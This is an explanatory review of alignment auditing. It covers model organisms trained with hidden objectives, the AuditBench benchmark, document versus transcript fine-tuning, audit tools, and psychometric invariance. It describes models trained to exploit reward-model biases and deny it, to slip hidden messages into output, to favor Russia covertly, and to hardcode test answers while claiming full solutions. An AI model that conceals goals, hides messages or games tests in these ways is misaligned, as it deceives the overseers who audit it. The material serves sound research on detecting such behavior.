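# Do audit tools work equally well however a hidden behavior was trained into a model?

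## Hidden behaviors, model organisms and the tools used to audit them

An alignment audit is a systematic search for objectives or tendencies that an AI model's developers did not intend. The models discussed here are large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as Claude. Auditors question the model, inspect the numbers it computes while processing text, sometimes search its training data, and then state what they believe is wrong with it. Anthropic, which develops Claude, ran such an audit on Claude Opus 4 before releasing it in 2025.

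An audit that finds nothing is hard to interpret, because the model may have no bad tendency or it may have one that the tools missed. With an ordinary model, nobody knows which is true. Researchers therefore test their tools on *model organisms*, which are models they have deliberately trained to have a known behavior. It is called a *hidden behavior* because the auditor isn't told what it is and has to identify it. The people who trained the model know the behavior, so they can check the auditor's answer.

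Researchers can train the same hidden behavior into a model in more than one way, though. For example, they can instill a secret sympathy for Russia with documents that describe the sympathy or with conversations that display it. If a tool finds the sympathy in a model trained on the documents but not in one trained on the conversations, its score depends partly on the *training route*, meaning the type of data, the training objective, any other data the researchers mixed in, and any further training to make the model deny the behavior. Such a score is a weak guide to how well the tool would work on models whose bad tendencies nobody planted.

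### The 2025 auditing game and its successors

Anthropic's *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (Samuel Marks and colleagues, March 2025) set the pattern for this research with a blind game. A "red team" trained a single model behind an information barrier and gave it to four "blue teams", who didn't know the model's objective or how it had been trained in.

The intended objective was to do whatever reward models score highly. Developers train chatbots partly by reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which a second network, the reward model, scores the chatbot's responses in imitation of human judges. The red team invented 52 mistakes that reward models might make, such as giving a high score to any recipe that contains chocolate, even an omelette. The team trained Claude 3.5 Haiku on generated documents that described these mistakes as real, and then trained it further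 to exploit 47 of them. The finished model also exploited the five that the further training had left out. Nothing links the 52 habits except that reward models supposedly score them highly, so the red team could be fairly confident that the model was doing whatever it had learned reward models score highly. The model also said so when asked, which would have made the audit too easy, so the red team trained it in parallel never to admit the reason.

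After an open-ended investigation, the blue teams were told about one of the 52 habits and had to explain its root cause and list the model's other habits with the same cause. Three of the four teams succeeded, the fastest with one researcher in 90 minutes. The team that failed was the only one without access to the training data.

It is less clear than that score suggests how much credit the tools deserve. Each successful team broke through by finding a small part of the training data, the documents about reward models, and the rest was easy after that. The fastest team found them with a sparse autoencoder, a tool for breaking a model's activations into recognizable concepts. Anthropic's researchers later typed the same query into an ordinary semantic search over the training data and found the documents just as well, so the team's success was weaker evidence than it first seemed that the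 autoencoder had extracted hidden knowledge from the model. The autoencoder was more useful than semantic search for explaining the chocolate omelette. Searching the data for similar text returns only more recipes, but the autoencoder showed that concepts about reward model biases were active while the model wrote the recipe. Switching those concepts on and off showed that they helped cause the model to add chocolate.

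The training route raises a further concern, because the model had read many documents stating that AI systems game their reward models. In the discussion below the announcement, one of the researchers acknowledged that this was plausibly quite important for all the auditing techniques. The auditing game had one model and four teams, so it could not show how the same techniques would have performed without such documents.

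An auditing game with human auditors is hard to repeat, because they cannot replay it once they know the answer, they differ in skill, and there are too few experts for meaningful statistics. In July 2025 Anthropic therefore introduced automated auditors, including an *investigator agent*, a language model that questions the target model with a given set of tools and then guesses the hidden behavior. Researchers can start many copies from the same state, give some of them an extra tool, and compare the *detection rate*, the share of audit runs that identify the behavior correctly. Because the agent can start each audit without knowing the answer, building many target models becomes worthwhile. Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) released 56 of them in *AuditBench*, which cover 14 hidden behaviors trained in by several methods.

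### The same behavior, trained in two ways

One of those 14 behaviors is a subtle preference for Russia's geopolitical interests that surfaces in policy discussions. Sheshadri and colleagues trained it into Llama 3.3 70B, a model with downloadable weights, which played a fictitious assistant named PRISM-4. They used *fine-tuning*, which means training an already trained model further on a smaller dataset. In supervised fine-tuning (SFT), the model learns to predict each next token (a word or piece of a word) in the dataset's texts. Both routes below use SFT, but on different texts.

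*Transcript distillation* (TD) trains the model on example conversations in which the assistant shows the behavior. A language model writes a plan for each conversation and a set of scenarios, including borderline ones in which the preference should not show. A version of Claude Sonnet, instructed to play PRISM-4 with its preference for Russia, then writes the assistant's replies. For example, if the user asks how European countries should handle a dispute over gas, the reply slightly favors Moscow. Sheshadri and colleagues generated 3,000 such transcripts for each behavior and added 3,000 ordinary conversations so that the model would behave normally on most inputs. The transcripts don't have to state that PRISM-4 favors Russia, because the model learns to reproduce the slant in the replies.

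In *synthetic document fine-tuning* (SDF), the documents state that PRISM-4 favors Russia without having to demonstrate it. The process starts from a "universe context", here a fictional account of researchers who discover the preference in PRISM-4, together with about ten key facts about how the model shows this preference. A language model then expands this material in stages. In the pipeline from *Believe It or Not* (Slocum, Minder and colleagues, 2025), it proposes types of document (academic papers, news articles, textbooks), then specific ideas within each type, then writes the documents, and finally criticizes and revises them. Sheshadri and colleagues used this pipeline to generate 40,000 documents per behavior.

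Training a model on documents about a behavior can produce that behavior. In *Training on Documents About Reward Hacking Induces Reward Hacking*, Hu, Wright and colleagues report that documents which merely discuss Claude's tendency to game its scoring can raise or lower that tendency. In the Russian example, the behavior appears only if the model combines two claims. The claim that PRISM-4 favors Russia comes from the documents, and the claim that the model is PRISM-4 comes from a system prompt (standing instructions placed before the conversation).

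The two routes also differ in which tokens count. Fine-tuning minimizes the loss

$$L = -\sum_{t \in S} \log p(x_t \mid x_{<t}),$$

where $p(x_t \mid x_{<t})$ is the probability that the model gives to token $x_t$ after all the tokens before it. In SDF the set $S$ covers essentially the whole document, as in the original training on web text. In TD, as Sheshadri and colleagues ran it, $S$ contains only the assistant's messages, so the model gets no practice in writing the user's side. What else goes into the dataset matters too. Slocum and colleagues mixed in one ordinary web page for every synthetic document, because otherwise the model brought up the implanted material in answer to unrelated questions.

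Researchers rarely update all the weights of a large model for this. Low-rank adaptation, which *LoRA* (2021) introduced, freezes each original weight matrix $W$ and learns a correction $BA$, so the model computes with $W + BA$. The matrices $B$ and $A$ are long and thin, and their shared inner dimension, the rank, limits how complicated the correction can be. For a square matrix with 8,192 rows, the rank of 64 that Sheshadri and colleagues used reduces the number of trainable values from 67 million to about one million. The correction, called an adapter, is separate from the original weights, so researchers can store it, swap it or add it to another adapter.

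Some model organisms are trained with direct preference optimization (DPO), which uses pairs of responses to the same prompt, one preferred and one rejected. The preferred response would be the one that shows the hidden behavior. *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023) showed how to train on such pairs with a simple classification loss that favors the preferred response, without a separate reward model or reinforcement learning.

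A model trained on either kind of data may still admit its behavior when an auditor asks. Many studies therefore add *concealment training*, a second stage that teaches the model not to admit it. This stage uses either SFT or Kahneman-Tversky Optimization (KTO), which trains the model on responses individually labeled as good or bad.

### Black-box tools

Black-box tools use only a model's inputs and outputs. The simplest is *chat*, in which the auditor sets a system prompt, sends messages and follows up on the answers, as any user could. Chat may be enough to find a behavior that shows in everyday replies, but a preference for Russia, for example, will stay hidden until the auditor happens to bring up foreign policy.

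In *prefilling*, the auditor writes the opening words of the model's answer and lets the model continue from there. This gets past the point at which a model would normally begin a denial. In the 2025 game, one opening imitated a private scratchpad and ended with "I should remember not to mention", and the model sometimes continued by naming reward models.

Chat models process a conversation as one long text with markers that show whose turn it is. In *user persona sampling*, the auditor ends the input with the marker that opens the user's turn, and the model writes what a user might say. The game's red team had trained the model to conceal its hidden objective only in the assistant's replies, and the simulated user sometimes asked about that objective directly.

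*Raw text completion* omits all the markers. The auditor supplies the beginning of a letter or an article, and the model continues it as it would have continued a web page during its original training. Habits of the assistant role, including silence about the behavior, may not carry over to this setting. The setting also resembles SDF, where the model learned the behavior from plain documents.

All of these depend on the auditor's skill in choosing inputs. *Scaffolded* versions of prefilling, user persona sampling and text completion instead use an auxiliary model to write a varied batch of inputs, 20 or 100 at a time in AuditBench. The tool runs the target model on the batch and returns each input with its output. The investigator agent can give a hint, such as a suspected topic, to direct the next batch.

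*Petri* automates longer conversations. A researcher writes seed instructions, which are short descriptions of scenarios to try. For each one, an auditor model plays the users and simulates the software tools around the target. It can also roll the conversation back to try a different approach. A judge model then scores the transcripts for traits such as deception so that people can read the worst ones first. Anthropic released Petri as open-source software and has since handed its development to Meridian Labs, a nonprofit. Petri has been part of the alignment assessment of every Claude model since Claude Sonnet 4.5. Its coverage depends on the seed instructions, so if none of them leads to foreign policy, Petri is unlikely to reveal the preference for Russia.

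### White-box tools

White-box tools read or change a model's internal activations or weights. Most of them work on the *residual stream*, a vector of several thousand numbers that the model keeps for each token. Every layer reads this vector and adds to it. After the last layer, the model multiplies the vector by a fixed *unembedding matrix* $W_U$ to get a score, or *logit*, for each token in the vocabulary. It then converts these scores into probabilities for the next token.

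A *steering vector* shifts the residual stream in a chosen direction. To compute one, the auditor runs the model on contrasting texts, such as an honest and a dishonest reply to the same prompt, and subtracts one set of activations from the other. The auditor then adds a multiple of the difference to the residual stream while the model answers new questions. The multiple needs tuning because a large one makes the output incoherent.

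A *sparse autoencoder* (SAE) is a small separate network that converts an activation vector $h$ into a much longer list of numbers $z$, nearly all of them zero, from which it can approximately reconstruct $h$; *Navigating the Concept Space of Language Models* (2026) gives the standard form. Each entry of $z$ is a *feature*, which researchers label by looking at the texts on which it is most active. *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (2023) reported that such features are easier to interpret than those of comparable methods. Auditors then look for suspicious labels among the active features. Training an SAE takes a large body of activations, so auditors often apply one trained on the original model to the fine-tuned version.

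The *logit lens* is a simpler tool that applies the unembedding matrix to the residual stream at an intermediate layer, as though the network ended there, and lists the highest-scoring tokens. It relies on middle layers encoding information the same way as the last one, and in early layers the lists are mostly gibberish.

The *Jacobian lens* corrects for that. For each layer $\ell$, Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, computed how a small change in the residual stream $h_\ell$ shifts the final layer at the same and all later tokens, and averaged the result over a thousand prompts into one matrix $J_\ell$. The lens reads off

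$$\mathrm{softmax}(W_U\,\mathrm{norm}(J_\ell h_\ell)),$$

where norm is the model's usual rescaling and softmax turns scores into probabilities; without $J_\ell$ this is the logit lens. Because of the averaging, the top tokens are words that the activation tends to make the model say at some point, whether or not it says them in this conversation. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field, point out that the lens works mainly with single tokens and is most informative in the middle layers, so a concept that takes several tokens to spell may be hard to recognize.

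An *activation oracle* lets an auditor ask about a model's activations in plain language. In *Activation Oracles*, Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025) trained a language model to accept a target model's activations at placeholder positions in its prompt and answer questions about them. In their main example, the target hints at a secret word, "tree", without saying it, and the oracle identifies the word from the target's activations. They trained the oracle only on the original model's activations, so using it to audit a fine-tuned version depends on its skill carrying over. Barez and colleagues caution that an oracle may reconstruct the target's prompt from the activations and guess the answer from that prompt, in which case its answer reveals little about the target.

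*Model diffing* compares a model with its predecessor, usually the same model before fine-tuning. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (Minder, Dumas and colleagues, 2025) describes the activation difference lens, which runs both models on unrelated web text, averages the difference in their activations over the first few tokens, and decodes that difference into words or uses it as a steering vector. Other versions don't need access to the models' internals. *Diff Mining* (Kocher, West and colleagues, 2026) subtracts the predecessor's logits from the fine-tuned model's at each position in a general text collection and counts which tokens most often rank among the largest increases. Diffing requires access to the predecessor, which an outside auditor may not have. It also detects everything that fine-tuning changed, including the subject and format of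 the training texts, so a successful diff on an SDF model may reflect 40,000 documents about PRISM-4 as much as the preference for Russia.

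## What it means for a tool to measure the same thing in every model

If model diffing picks up the training documents as well as the behavior, it will succeed more often on an SDF model than on a TD model with an equally strong preference for Russia. Its detection rate will then partly measure the training route. Psychometricians, who design school tests and questionnaires, have dealt with the same problem for decades. They say that a test without this problem has *measurement invariance*.

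Suppose pupils at two schools take the same arithmetic test. One word problem is about cricket scores, and only the first school plays cricket. Arithmetic ability is a *latent* quantity, meaning examiners can't observe it and have to infer it from the answers. If a pupil from the first school is more likely to solve the cricket problem than an equally able pupil from the second because she knows what an over is, the problem measures knowledge of cricket as well as arithmetic ability.

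The psychometrician William Meredith gave the standard definition in 1993. As Sühr, Dorner and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, write it, a score $X$ is measurement invariant if

$$F(X \mid \xi = y,\, g) = F(X \mid \xi = y)$$

for every group $g$ and every level $y$ of the latent quantity $\xi$, where $F$ is the probability distribution of the score. In words, if you already know a pupil's ability, knowing her school doesn't improve your prediction of her score. The condition covers the whole distribution, so the test would also fail it if cricketers had the same average as other pupils of equal ability but more erratic scores.

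Leitgöb, Seddig and colleagues (2023), in *Measurement invariance in the social sciences*, warn against confusing invariance with equal scores. If the second school teaches arithmetic better, its pupils should score higher even on a perfectly invariant test. The schools can also have equal averages on a test that isn't invariant, because the first school's head start on the cricket problem may make up for weaker arithmetic. A failure of invariance doesn't by itself show whether the test is flawed or the ability works differently in the two groups.

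### Four levels of invariance

To test for invariance, researchers need a model of how the latent quantity produces the answers. For scores on a continuous scale they usually take a straight line:

$$x_i = \alpha_i + \lambda_i \xi + \varepsilon_i$$

Here $x_i$ is the score on item $i$. The intercept $\alpha_i$ is the expected score when $\xi = 0$, the loading $\lambda_i$ is the number of points that one more unit of ability adds, and $\varepsilon_i$ is random error. If knowing cricket is worth one point at every level of ability, the first school has a higher intercept on the cricket problem. If a bad translation makes pupils guess, their ability affects their scores less, so the loading is lower.

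An audit run either identifies the behavior or doesn't, and a straight line would sooner or later predict a probability above 100%. Item response theory, the branch of psychometrics that deals with such results, uses the log-odds instead:

$$\mathrm{logit}\,P = \ln\frac{P}{1-P} = a_i(\theta - b_i)$$

$P$ is the probability of success and $\theta$ is the latent quantity, which takes the place of $\xi$ above. The difficulty $b_i$ is the level of ability at which a pupil has an even chance of success. The discrimination $a_i$ describes how sharply the item separates more able pupils from less able ones. A pupil one unit above the difficulty has a 73% chance of success if $a_i = 1$ and an 88% chance if $a_i = 2$. Multiplying out the bracket gives a straight line again, with loading $a_i$ and intercept $-a_i b_i$. Dhar, Peng and Søgaard (2026), in *Does Item Response Theory Generalize Across Languages?*,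 apply this model to the answers of language models, along with a simpler version in which every item has the same discrimination.

Psychometricians distinguish four levels of invariance, each adding a condition to the one before. *Configural* invariance means that the same items reflect the same latent quantity in every group, though perhaps to different degrees. Researchers can then say that the test is about arithmetic at both schools, but they can't compare numbers between them. *Metric* invariance adds equal loadings, so a unit of ability adds the same number of points at both schools. Researchers can then compare relationships, such as how much ability rises with each hour of tutoring. They still can't compare averages, because the cricketers may be getting a free point. *Scalar* invariance adds equal intercepts, which rules out the free point, so researchers can compare the schools'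 average ability.

*Strict* invariance also requires equal error variances, which makes the spread and reliability of raw scores comparable too. If the errors are independent and normally distributed, strict invariance satisfies Meredith's full definition, because nothing else in the linear model could differ between pupils of equal ability. Yes/no results have no separate error variance to check, because their variance is $P(1-P)$. Equal values of $a$ and $b$ are therefore enough to make the distributions equal.

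Researchers fit a series of models, each holding one more set of parameters equal across the groups, and check how much worse the fit becomes. One common measure of fit is the comparative fit index, which is close to 1 for a good model. Leitgöb and colleagues give a drop of about 0.01 as the usual limit. In a typical case from *In Silico Development of Psychometric Scales* (2025), a language model simulated the questionnaire answers of men and women. The index was 0.954 for the configural model and 0.953 with equal loadings, but fell to 0.932 with equal intercepts. By that limit, one could compare relationships between variables across the simulated men and women, but not the two groups' averages.

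### Trained models as pupils, tools as questions

In an audit, we can treat each trained model as a pupil, each audit tool as a test question and each training route as a school. An answer is right if the audit run identifies the hidden behavior. AuditBench is then a test whose questions are the 13 tool configurations that Sheshadri and colleagues compared. An investigator agent audited each of the 56 models 16 times with each configuration, which gives 11,648 yes/no results. The agent ended each run with ten predictions, and a language model marked the run as a success if any of them matched the true behavior. The models form four groups of 14, one for each combination of the method that instilled the behavior (TD or SDF) and the method used for concealment training (SFT or KTO). A tool has a low difficulty $b$ if it works even on models that are hard to audit.

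This method suits audits better than surveys in one respect. Researchers can train the same 14 behaviors by every route, so every group of models has the same behaviors, whereas sociologists can't assign people to countries.

The analogy with a pupil taking a test is weaker in other respects. A pupil answers alone, but the result of an audit run also depends on the investigator agent and on the model that marks its predictions. Every configuration in AuditBench also includes ordinary chat. If a model flatters its users, the agent can discover this by chatting, whichever extra tool it has, so all 13 configurations tend to succeed together. Item response models normally assume that results on different items are independent among pupils of equal ability, and the shared chat access makes that assumption less plausible.

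It is also unclear what $\theta$ stands for. People had an idea of arithmetic ability before anyone wrote a test of it, but they have no settled idea of what audit tools jointly measure. $\theta$ could be the strength of the behavior, for which a natural measure is the expression rate (the share of relevant prompts on which the model shows the behavior), or it could be how readily the model talks about the behavior. In *How to train your model organism* (2026), an auditing agent tried to recover biases that researchers had planted in clinical model organisms. Its success with black-box tools had a correlation of 0.79 with how often a model put its bias into words.

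The three white-box tools in that experiment had less uniform effects. All three helped on models with a racial bias, but steering lowered the agent's recovery by 0.21 on models with an age bias. A single $\theta$ for every tool may therefore be too simple. Bogdan and de Valois-Franklin (2026), in *Machine Psychometrics*, raise a similar worry about accuracy scores. A model may answer wrongly because it lacks the knowledge, misreads the task or puts helpfulness above accuracy, and a single score does not distinguish these causes.

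Researchers can also define $\theta$ from the tools, as whatever makes some models easier to audit than others across the whole set of tools. This can fairly be called "auditability". Researchers then don't have to say in advance what the tools respond to, but this definition greatly affects what counts as a failure of invariance.

### Harder to audit, or a different test?

Suppose tool A identifies the hidden behavior in 80% of runs on models trained by route 1, and tool B identifies it in 50%. Models trained by route 2 express the behavior exactly as often as the route 1 models, and the tools give one of two outcomes on them.

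| | Route 1 | Route 2, even drop | Route 2, reversal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tool A | 80% | 50% | 20% |
| Tool B | 50% | 20% | 50% |

In log-odds, 80% is 1.39, 50% is 0 and 20% is −1.39. In the even drop, then, both tools lose 1.39.

If researchers match the models on expression rate, $\theta$ is the same on both routes, so an invariant tool should have the same detection rate on both. The even drop in detection rate therefore breaks invariance for both tools. This is the comparison that matters to an auditor who has found nothing and wants to know how strong a behavior the tools could have missed, because the answer depends on the route.

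If researchers instead match the models on their results with the other tools, the even drop is not a violation. Suppose both tools have a discrimination of 1. On route 1, tool A's log-odds of success are then always 1.39 higher than tool B's. So if a route-1 model is hard enough that B succeeds only 20% of the time, A should succeed 50% of the time, which matches the results on route 2. The route-2 models therefore look like hard route-1 models. The analysis records their greater *overall difficulty* as a lower $\theta$, and the gap between the tools stays the same.

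A difference in $\theta$ can't explain the reversal. Tool B does equally well on both routes, which implies that $\theta$ is the same on both, so tool A should still succeed 80% of the time. That holds for any positive discriminations, so the two tools can't be measuring the same $\theta$ in the same way on both routes. Psychometricians call it *differential functioning* when an item or tool gives different results in groups that are equal on the thing measured. Anyone who used the route-1 results to choose a tool for route-2 models would choose the wrong one.

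The reversal doesn't show which tool changed. The results fit equally well if $\theta$ stayed the same and A became harder by 2.77, or if $\theta$ fell by 2.77, A's difficulty stayed the same, and B became easier by 2.77. To choose between these explanations, researchers need either an outside measure of $\theta$ or an *anchor*, a tool they have reason to think works equally well on both routes. Here the expression rates are equal, so if strength of behavior is the right choice of $\theta$, A is the tool that changed.

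Uneven drops without a reversal are harder to judge. If A had a discrimination of 2 and B a discrimination of 1, a fall of one unit in $\theta$ would lower A's log-odds twice as much as B's, and both tools could still be measuring the same thing. Percentages can also make an even drop look uneven. If both tools lost another 1.39 in log-odds after the even drop, A would fall 30 percentage points, from 50% to 20%, and B only 14, from 20% to 6%.

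Large reversals occur in AuditBench, at least between behaviors. The investigator agent identified the tendency to defer to users in 41 of 64 runs with summaries of Petri's transcripts, but in only 17 with chat alone. For the animal welfare behavior, it succeeded in 37 runs with the summaries and 60 with chat alone. The difference in log-odds between the two configurations changed by about 4 from one behavior to the other, more than the 2.77 in the toy case. Petri's multi-turn conversations suit some behaviors better than others, and its default seed instructions mostly concern high-stakes sabotage. If researchers compared two training routes using different behaviors for each, they could easily mistake such a reversal for an effect of training.

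### Do comparisons need invariance?

Some researchers argue that groups can be compared without first establishing invariance. Welzel, Brunkert and colleagues (2023) make the fullest version of this argument in *Non-invariance?*, which concerns international surveys of values. They attribute much of the apparent non-invariance to arithmetic. If nearly everyone in a country answers 9 or 10 on a ten-point scale, the answers vary little, which shrinks the correlations between items and therefore the estimated loadings. An invariance test can then fail even if people in every country understand the questions in the same way.

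Welzel and colleagues also find that such failures do not affect how a construct relates to other variables, which they consider the better criterion. In a reply to an earlier critic, which Rudnev (2016) published as *Christian Welzel addresses my criticism*, Welzel objected to treating "internal coherence" as the gold standard, arguing that it leads scholars to discard constructs that are strongly linked to what they should predict.

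Other psychometricians reject the requirement on more general grounds. Scalar invariance means that items and groups don't interact, and interactions don't normally rule out averaging. Medical researchers, for example, report the average effect of a drug that helps some patients more than others. If the set of items is fixed, groups can be compared by their average over it. Dropping the items that behave differently may make the test worse, because the difference may be part of what the test is supposed to capture, and it can also leave each pair of countries with its own set of items.

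Meuleman, Żółtak and colleagues (2023), in *Why Measurement Invariance is Important in Comparative Research*, have three replies to Welzel's group:

1. Welzel and colleagues treat the items as parts that together make up a value, like the prices in a cost-of-living index, and not as symptoms of an underlying attitude. Meuleman and colleagues find too little theory behind that choice.
2. Factor models for ordered categories already exist, and they can handle answers that crowd the end of a scale.
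3. Checking a score against outside variables only works if the scores are comparable across groups, which is the assumption at issue.

In *Evidence of Validity Does not Rule out Systematic Bias*, Poortinga and colleagues add that results can show the expected links to other variables and still be biased. They support this with two simulations and data from the World Values Survey. Welzel's side answered both groups of critics in *Against the Mainstream* with a mathematical proof that differences in group averages on closed scales produce non-invariance as an artifact.

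The arithmetic argument partly applies to audits. A detection rate can't fall below zero, so two tools that both fail on every model trained by a given route will look alike there, even if they differ elsewhere. The log-odds model corrects for the compression of differences near 0% and 100%, much as Meuleman and colleagues suggest for surveys. But it can't recover information that isn't in the data, and 0 successes in 16 runs show only that a tool's success rate is low.

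The third reply applies to audits too, although the appeal to outside variables looks stronger for audits than for surveys because researchers know the hidden behavior and can measure its expression rate separately. Sheshadri and colleagues measured how strongly each model showed its behavior by generating 50 scenarios and having a language model score the responses. If that judge recognized the behavior more easily in TD models than in SDF models, a TD model and an SDF model with equal scores would differ in how strongly they showed it.

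The argument about averages holds for an auditor who always runs the same tools and wants only their combined success rate on each route. It doesn't help an auditor who picks a single tool based on its average. *A validity-guided workflow for robust large language model research in psychology* (2025) sensibly makes invariance a formal requirement when researchers compare groups on a construct and interpret the difference as a real difference in that construct. Comparing runs of a model across prompt variants doesn't require invariance, because that is a question of reliability. By this rule, an auditor can report that "the agent found the behavior less often in TD models" without an invariance test, but needs one to claim that "TD models have weaker hidden behaviors."

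### Earlier invariance studies of language models

Researchers have mostly tested invariance between language models and humans, on personality questionnaires. In *Challenging the Validity of Personality Tests for Large Language Models*, Sühr, Samadi and colleagues (2023) compared GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Llama 2 with about a million people who answered the same 50 items. People who agree that they are extraverted tend to disagree that they are introverted, but the models often agreed with both. The models scored between 0.6 and 1.5 on a measure of this bias, where the average person scores close to zero. In a second experiment, the models answered a different questionnaire while playing various personas, and their answers didn't fall into the five personality factors that human answers do. This is a failure at the configural level, so even the claim that the questionnaire measures extraversion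 in these models lacks support.

A larger comparison by Meyer and colleagues, which *GYROval* (2026) summarizes, covered 56 models and 29 questionnaires. Scores on items worded in opposite directions correlated between −0.69 and −0.82 in humans but between +0.61 and +0.81 in models. Response bias accounted for 81–90% of the variance in the models' answers, against 9–16% in people's. On questionnaires whose items were all worded in the same direction, the models' answers looked highly consistent, with Cronbach's alpha (a standard index of internal consistency) between 0.85 and 0.96. On balanced questionnaires, alpha fell toward zero or below. The answers had looked consistent because the models tended to agree with everything. Audit tools could also give matching results for a bad reason, for example if all of them detected leftover traces of synthetic documents.

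Later models come closer to human patterns but do not reach metric invariance. In *Psychometric Comparability of LLM-Based Digital Twins*, Zhang and Ma (2026) gave language models information about individual people and had them answer as those people would. Gemma-4-31B-it reproduced the expected five groups of personality items in one of the two datasets, regardless of which information it received. But in that dataset, no comparison between humans and their digital twins achieved metric invariance, and more than half of the items had significantly different loadings.

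Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė (2026), in *Plausible but Not Valid*, had 37 language models answer workplace questionnaires as Lithuanian employees. On the work engagement scale, 10 of the 37 had loadings that resembled those of real employees no more than if the items had been shuffled. The best language model's answers resembled the human data about as closely as a simple statistical model's did.

Invariance can be a fair standard for audits even though it already fails between human populations. *Scaling Law in LLM Simulated Personality* (2025) treats that failure as a reason to consider invariance a poor standard for language models. The objection is fair if the aim is to show that a model has a realistic personality, but an audit compares language models only with each other, not with people. The personality-style tests also fail Welzel's preferred criterion. Jung, Lutz and colleagues (2025),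 in *Do Psychometric Tests Work for Large Language Models?*, gave 17 models tests of sexism, racism and morality. The scores were moderately reliable, but they didn't match the models' behavior in practical tasks and sometimes ran in the opposite direction.

Work that compares language models with one another is more recent. The review *Large Language Model Psychometrics* (2025) described the study of differential functioning across model families as "nascent", and *Improving LLM Leaderboards with Psychometrical Methodology* (2025) noted that researchers had hardly examined whether loadings are the same in all language models.

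Some of the clearest evidence of differential functioning has since come from translation. *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report--Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (2026) reports that Xie and colleagues found that translating the same questionnaire item shifted models' scores by 5–20%. *Measuring Behavioural Signatures of Large Language Models through Psychometric Profiling* (2026), which covers nine models and seven instruments in two languages, likewise reports that language affects the measurement.

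Dhar and colleagues separated overall difficulty from differential functioning in translated benchmarks. They ran about 100 models on school mathematics problems in 11 languages and on general knowledge questions in seven. Because a language may be harder for the models overall, they first used the items with the most stable difficulty ranks to put each language on the same scale as English. Even after that correction, 48.3% of the mathematics items and 31.8% of the knowledge items were significantly harder or easier than in English. For these items, the shift changed the chance of a correct answer by roughly 38 percentage points. Discrimination varied more across languages than difficulty did. Correcting only for overall difficulty would leave all these differences in place, as it would the reversal between tools A and B.

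The closest precedent for audits is a study with models as respondents and model families as groups, by Zheng and Yang (2026), in *Are Near-Tied LLM Rankings Robust to Family-DIF-Guided Benchmark Recomposition?*. For item $i$, model $m$ and the model's family $f$, they use

$$\mathrm{logit}\,P_{im} = \eta_{im} + b_i + \delta_{if},$$

where $\eta_{im}$ is the contribution of the model's abilities, $b_i$ is the easiness of the item, and $\delta_{if}$ is any advantage or disadvantage that the family has on that item beyond what the abilities predict. In an audit, $\delta$ would belong to a tool and a training route. Zheng and Yang allowed for many dimensions of ability, because a single dimension could make an ordinary difference in skills look like differential functioning.

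They then rescored the models on the half of each benchmark where the $\delta$ values differed least between families. The overall rankings barely changed. But in four of the five benchmarks, 31–47% of the pairs of models from different families that had scored within one percentage point of each other swapped places, compared with 11–25% when the shorter benchmark was a random selection of similar items. In the fifth benchmark, such pairs swapped no more often than with the random selection. Two model organisms that look almost equally hard to audit might likewise swap places if different tools were used.

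Zheng and Yang don't claim that belonging to a family causes these effects, since the families differ in architecture, data and much else. Researchers who build model organisms can better isolate causes by keeping the base model and the behavior the same and changing one part of the training route at a time.

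## Training on documents compared with training on example conversations

AuditBench comes close to a controlled comparison of training on documents (SDF) and training on conversations (TD), because Sheshadri and colleagues used the same behaviors, base model, investigator agent and tools for both.

### The models and the investigator

Some of the behaviors appear in almost any conversation. One model flatters every user, and another encourages users to become emotionally attached to it. Others appear only in specific situations. The *contextual optimism* model gives Anthropic researchers only positive feedback and treats everyone else normally. The *data poisoning* model hides messages about AI welfare in its output, but only when the context suggests it is generating synthetic data. When a programming problem has no solution, the *hardcode test cases* model writes code that returns the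 answers needed to pass the tests and presents it as a complete solution.

The two kinds of training data differ in content as well as format. The documents describe researchers discovering the behavior in PRISM-4, so an SDF model has been trained on many accounts of successful audits of itself. Neither kind of data encourages the model to admit the behavior, even before concealment training. Sheshadri and colleagues specified that the PRISM-4 in the documents denies having the behavior, and they told the Claude model that wrote the assistant's side of the transcripts never to acknowledge it.

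The investigator agent is Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's smaller models. It investigates until it has written 25,000 tokens, not counting tool output. It needs only one right guess out of ten, and every model in the suite has a behavior to find, so a tool that produces many false leads is penalized only if they crowd out the right answer.

Three of the five white-box tools (the sparse autoencoder, the logit lens and the activation oracle) give the agent a fixed report, so it can't use these tools to investigate a specific topic it suspects. To produce the reports, Sheshadri and colleagues ran each target model on 50 generic investigation prompts, extracted its activations and filtered out what looked like noise. The other two tools are steering vectors, which act on any message the agent sends. One is derived from the contrast between honest and deceptive replies, and the other from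 the contrast between openings that tend to produce confessions and harmless ones. Sheshadri and colleagues tuned the filters and steering strengths on six SDF models and six TD models, so the tuning shouldn't favor either training method.

### Detection rates by tool and by training data

Averaged over all 56 models, only the scaffolded tools clearly beat plain conversation.

| What the agent had besides chat | Runs that identified the behavior |
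|---|---|
| Nothing | 35.5% |
| Prefilling, user persona sampling or text completion, without scaffolding | 34.5–35.0% |
| Scaffolded text completion | 58.0% |
| Scaffolded user persona sampling | 53.2% |
| Scaffolded prefilling | 51.6% |
| Summaries of Petri's transcripts | 30.9% |
| Honesty steering | 22.3% |

These are the revised rates. Sheshadri and colleagues reported about 37% for chat alone when they announced the benchmark in March 2026, but they later found an error in the KTO training data, retrained the affected models and reran the experiments.

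Scaffolding's benefit comes mostly on SDF models. Scaffolded text completion identified the behavior in 86.6% of runs on SDF models with SFT concealment and 82.6% on those with KTO concealment. Its overall average was 58.0%, which implies a rate of only about 31% on TD models. The success rate of chat alone varied much less. Among models with SFT concealment, it was 40.2% on SDF models and about 34% on TD models.

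The smaller of these differences may not mean much. Each group of models has 224 runs per tool but only 14 behaviors, so one behavior going from never found to always found would move the average by seven points. The difference for chat is about that size, but the 53-point difference for scaffolded text completion is too large for any single behavior to produce.

The log-odds of success are lower for models trained on transcripts than for models trained on documents, by about 0.3 with chat and about 2.5 with scaffolded text completion. The comparison is rough because the chat figures cover only the models with SFT concealment. Still, if a single latent quantity explained both drops, text completion would have to be roughly nine times as sensitive to it as chat. It is much more plausible that text completion picks up something that documents leave in a model and transcripts don't. However,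 AuditBench doesn't match its document-trained (SDF) and transcript-trained (TD) models on expression rate, so some of either drop could come from a difference in how strongly the models show the behavior.

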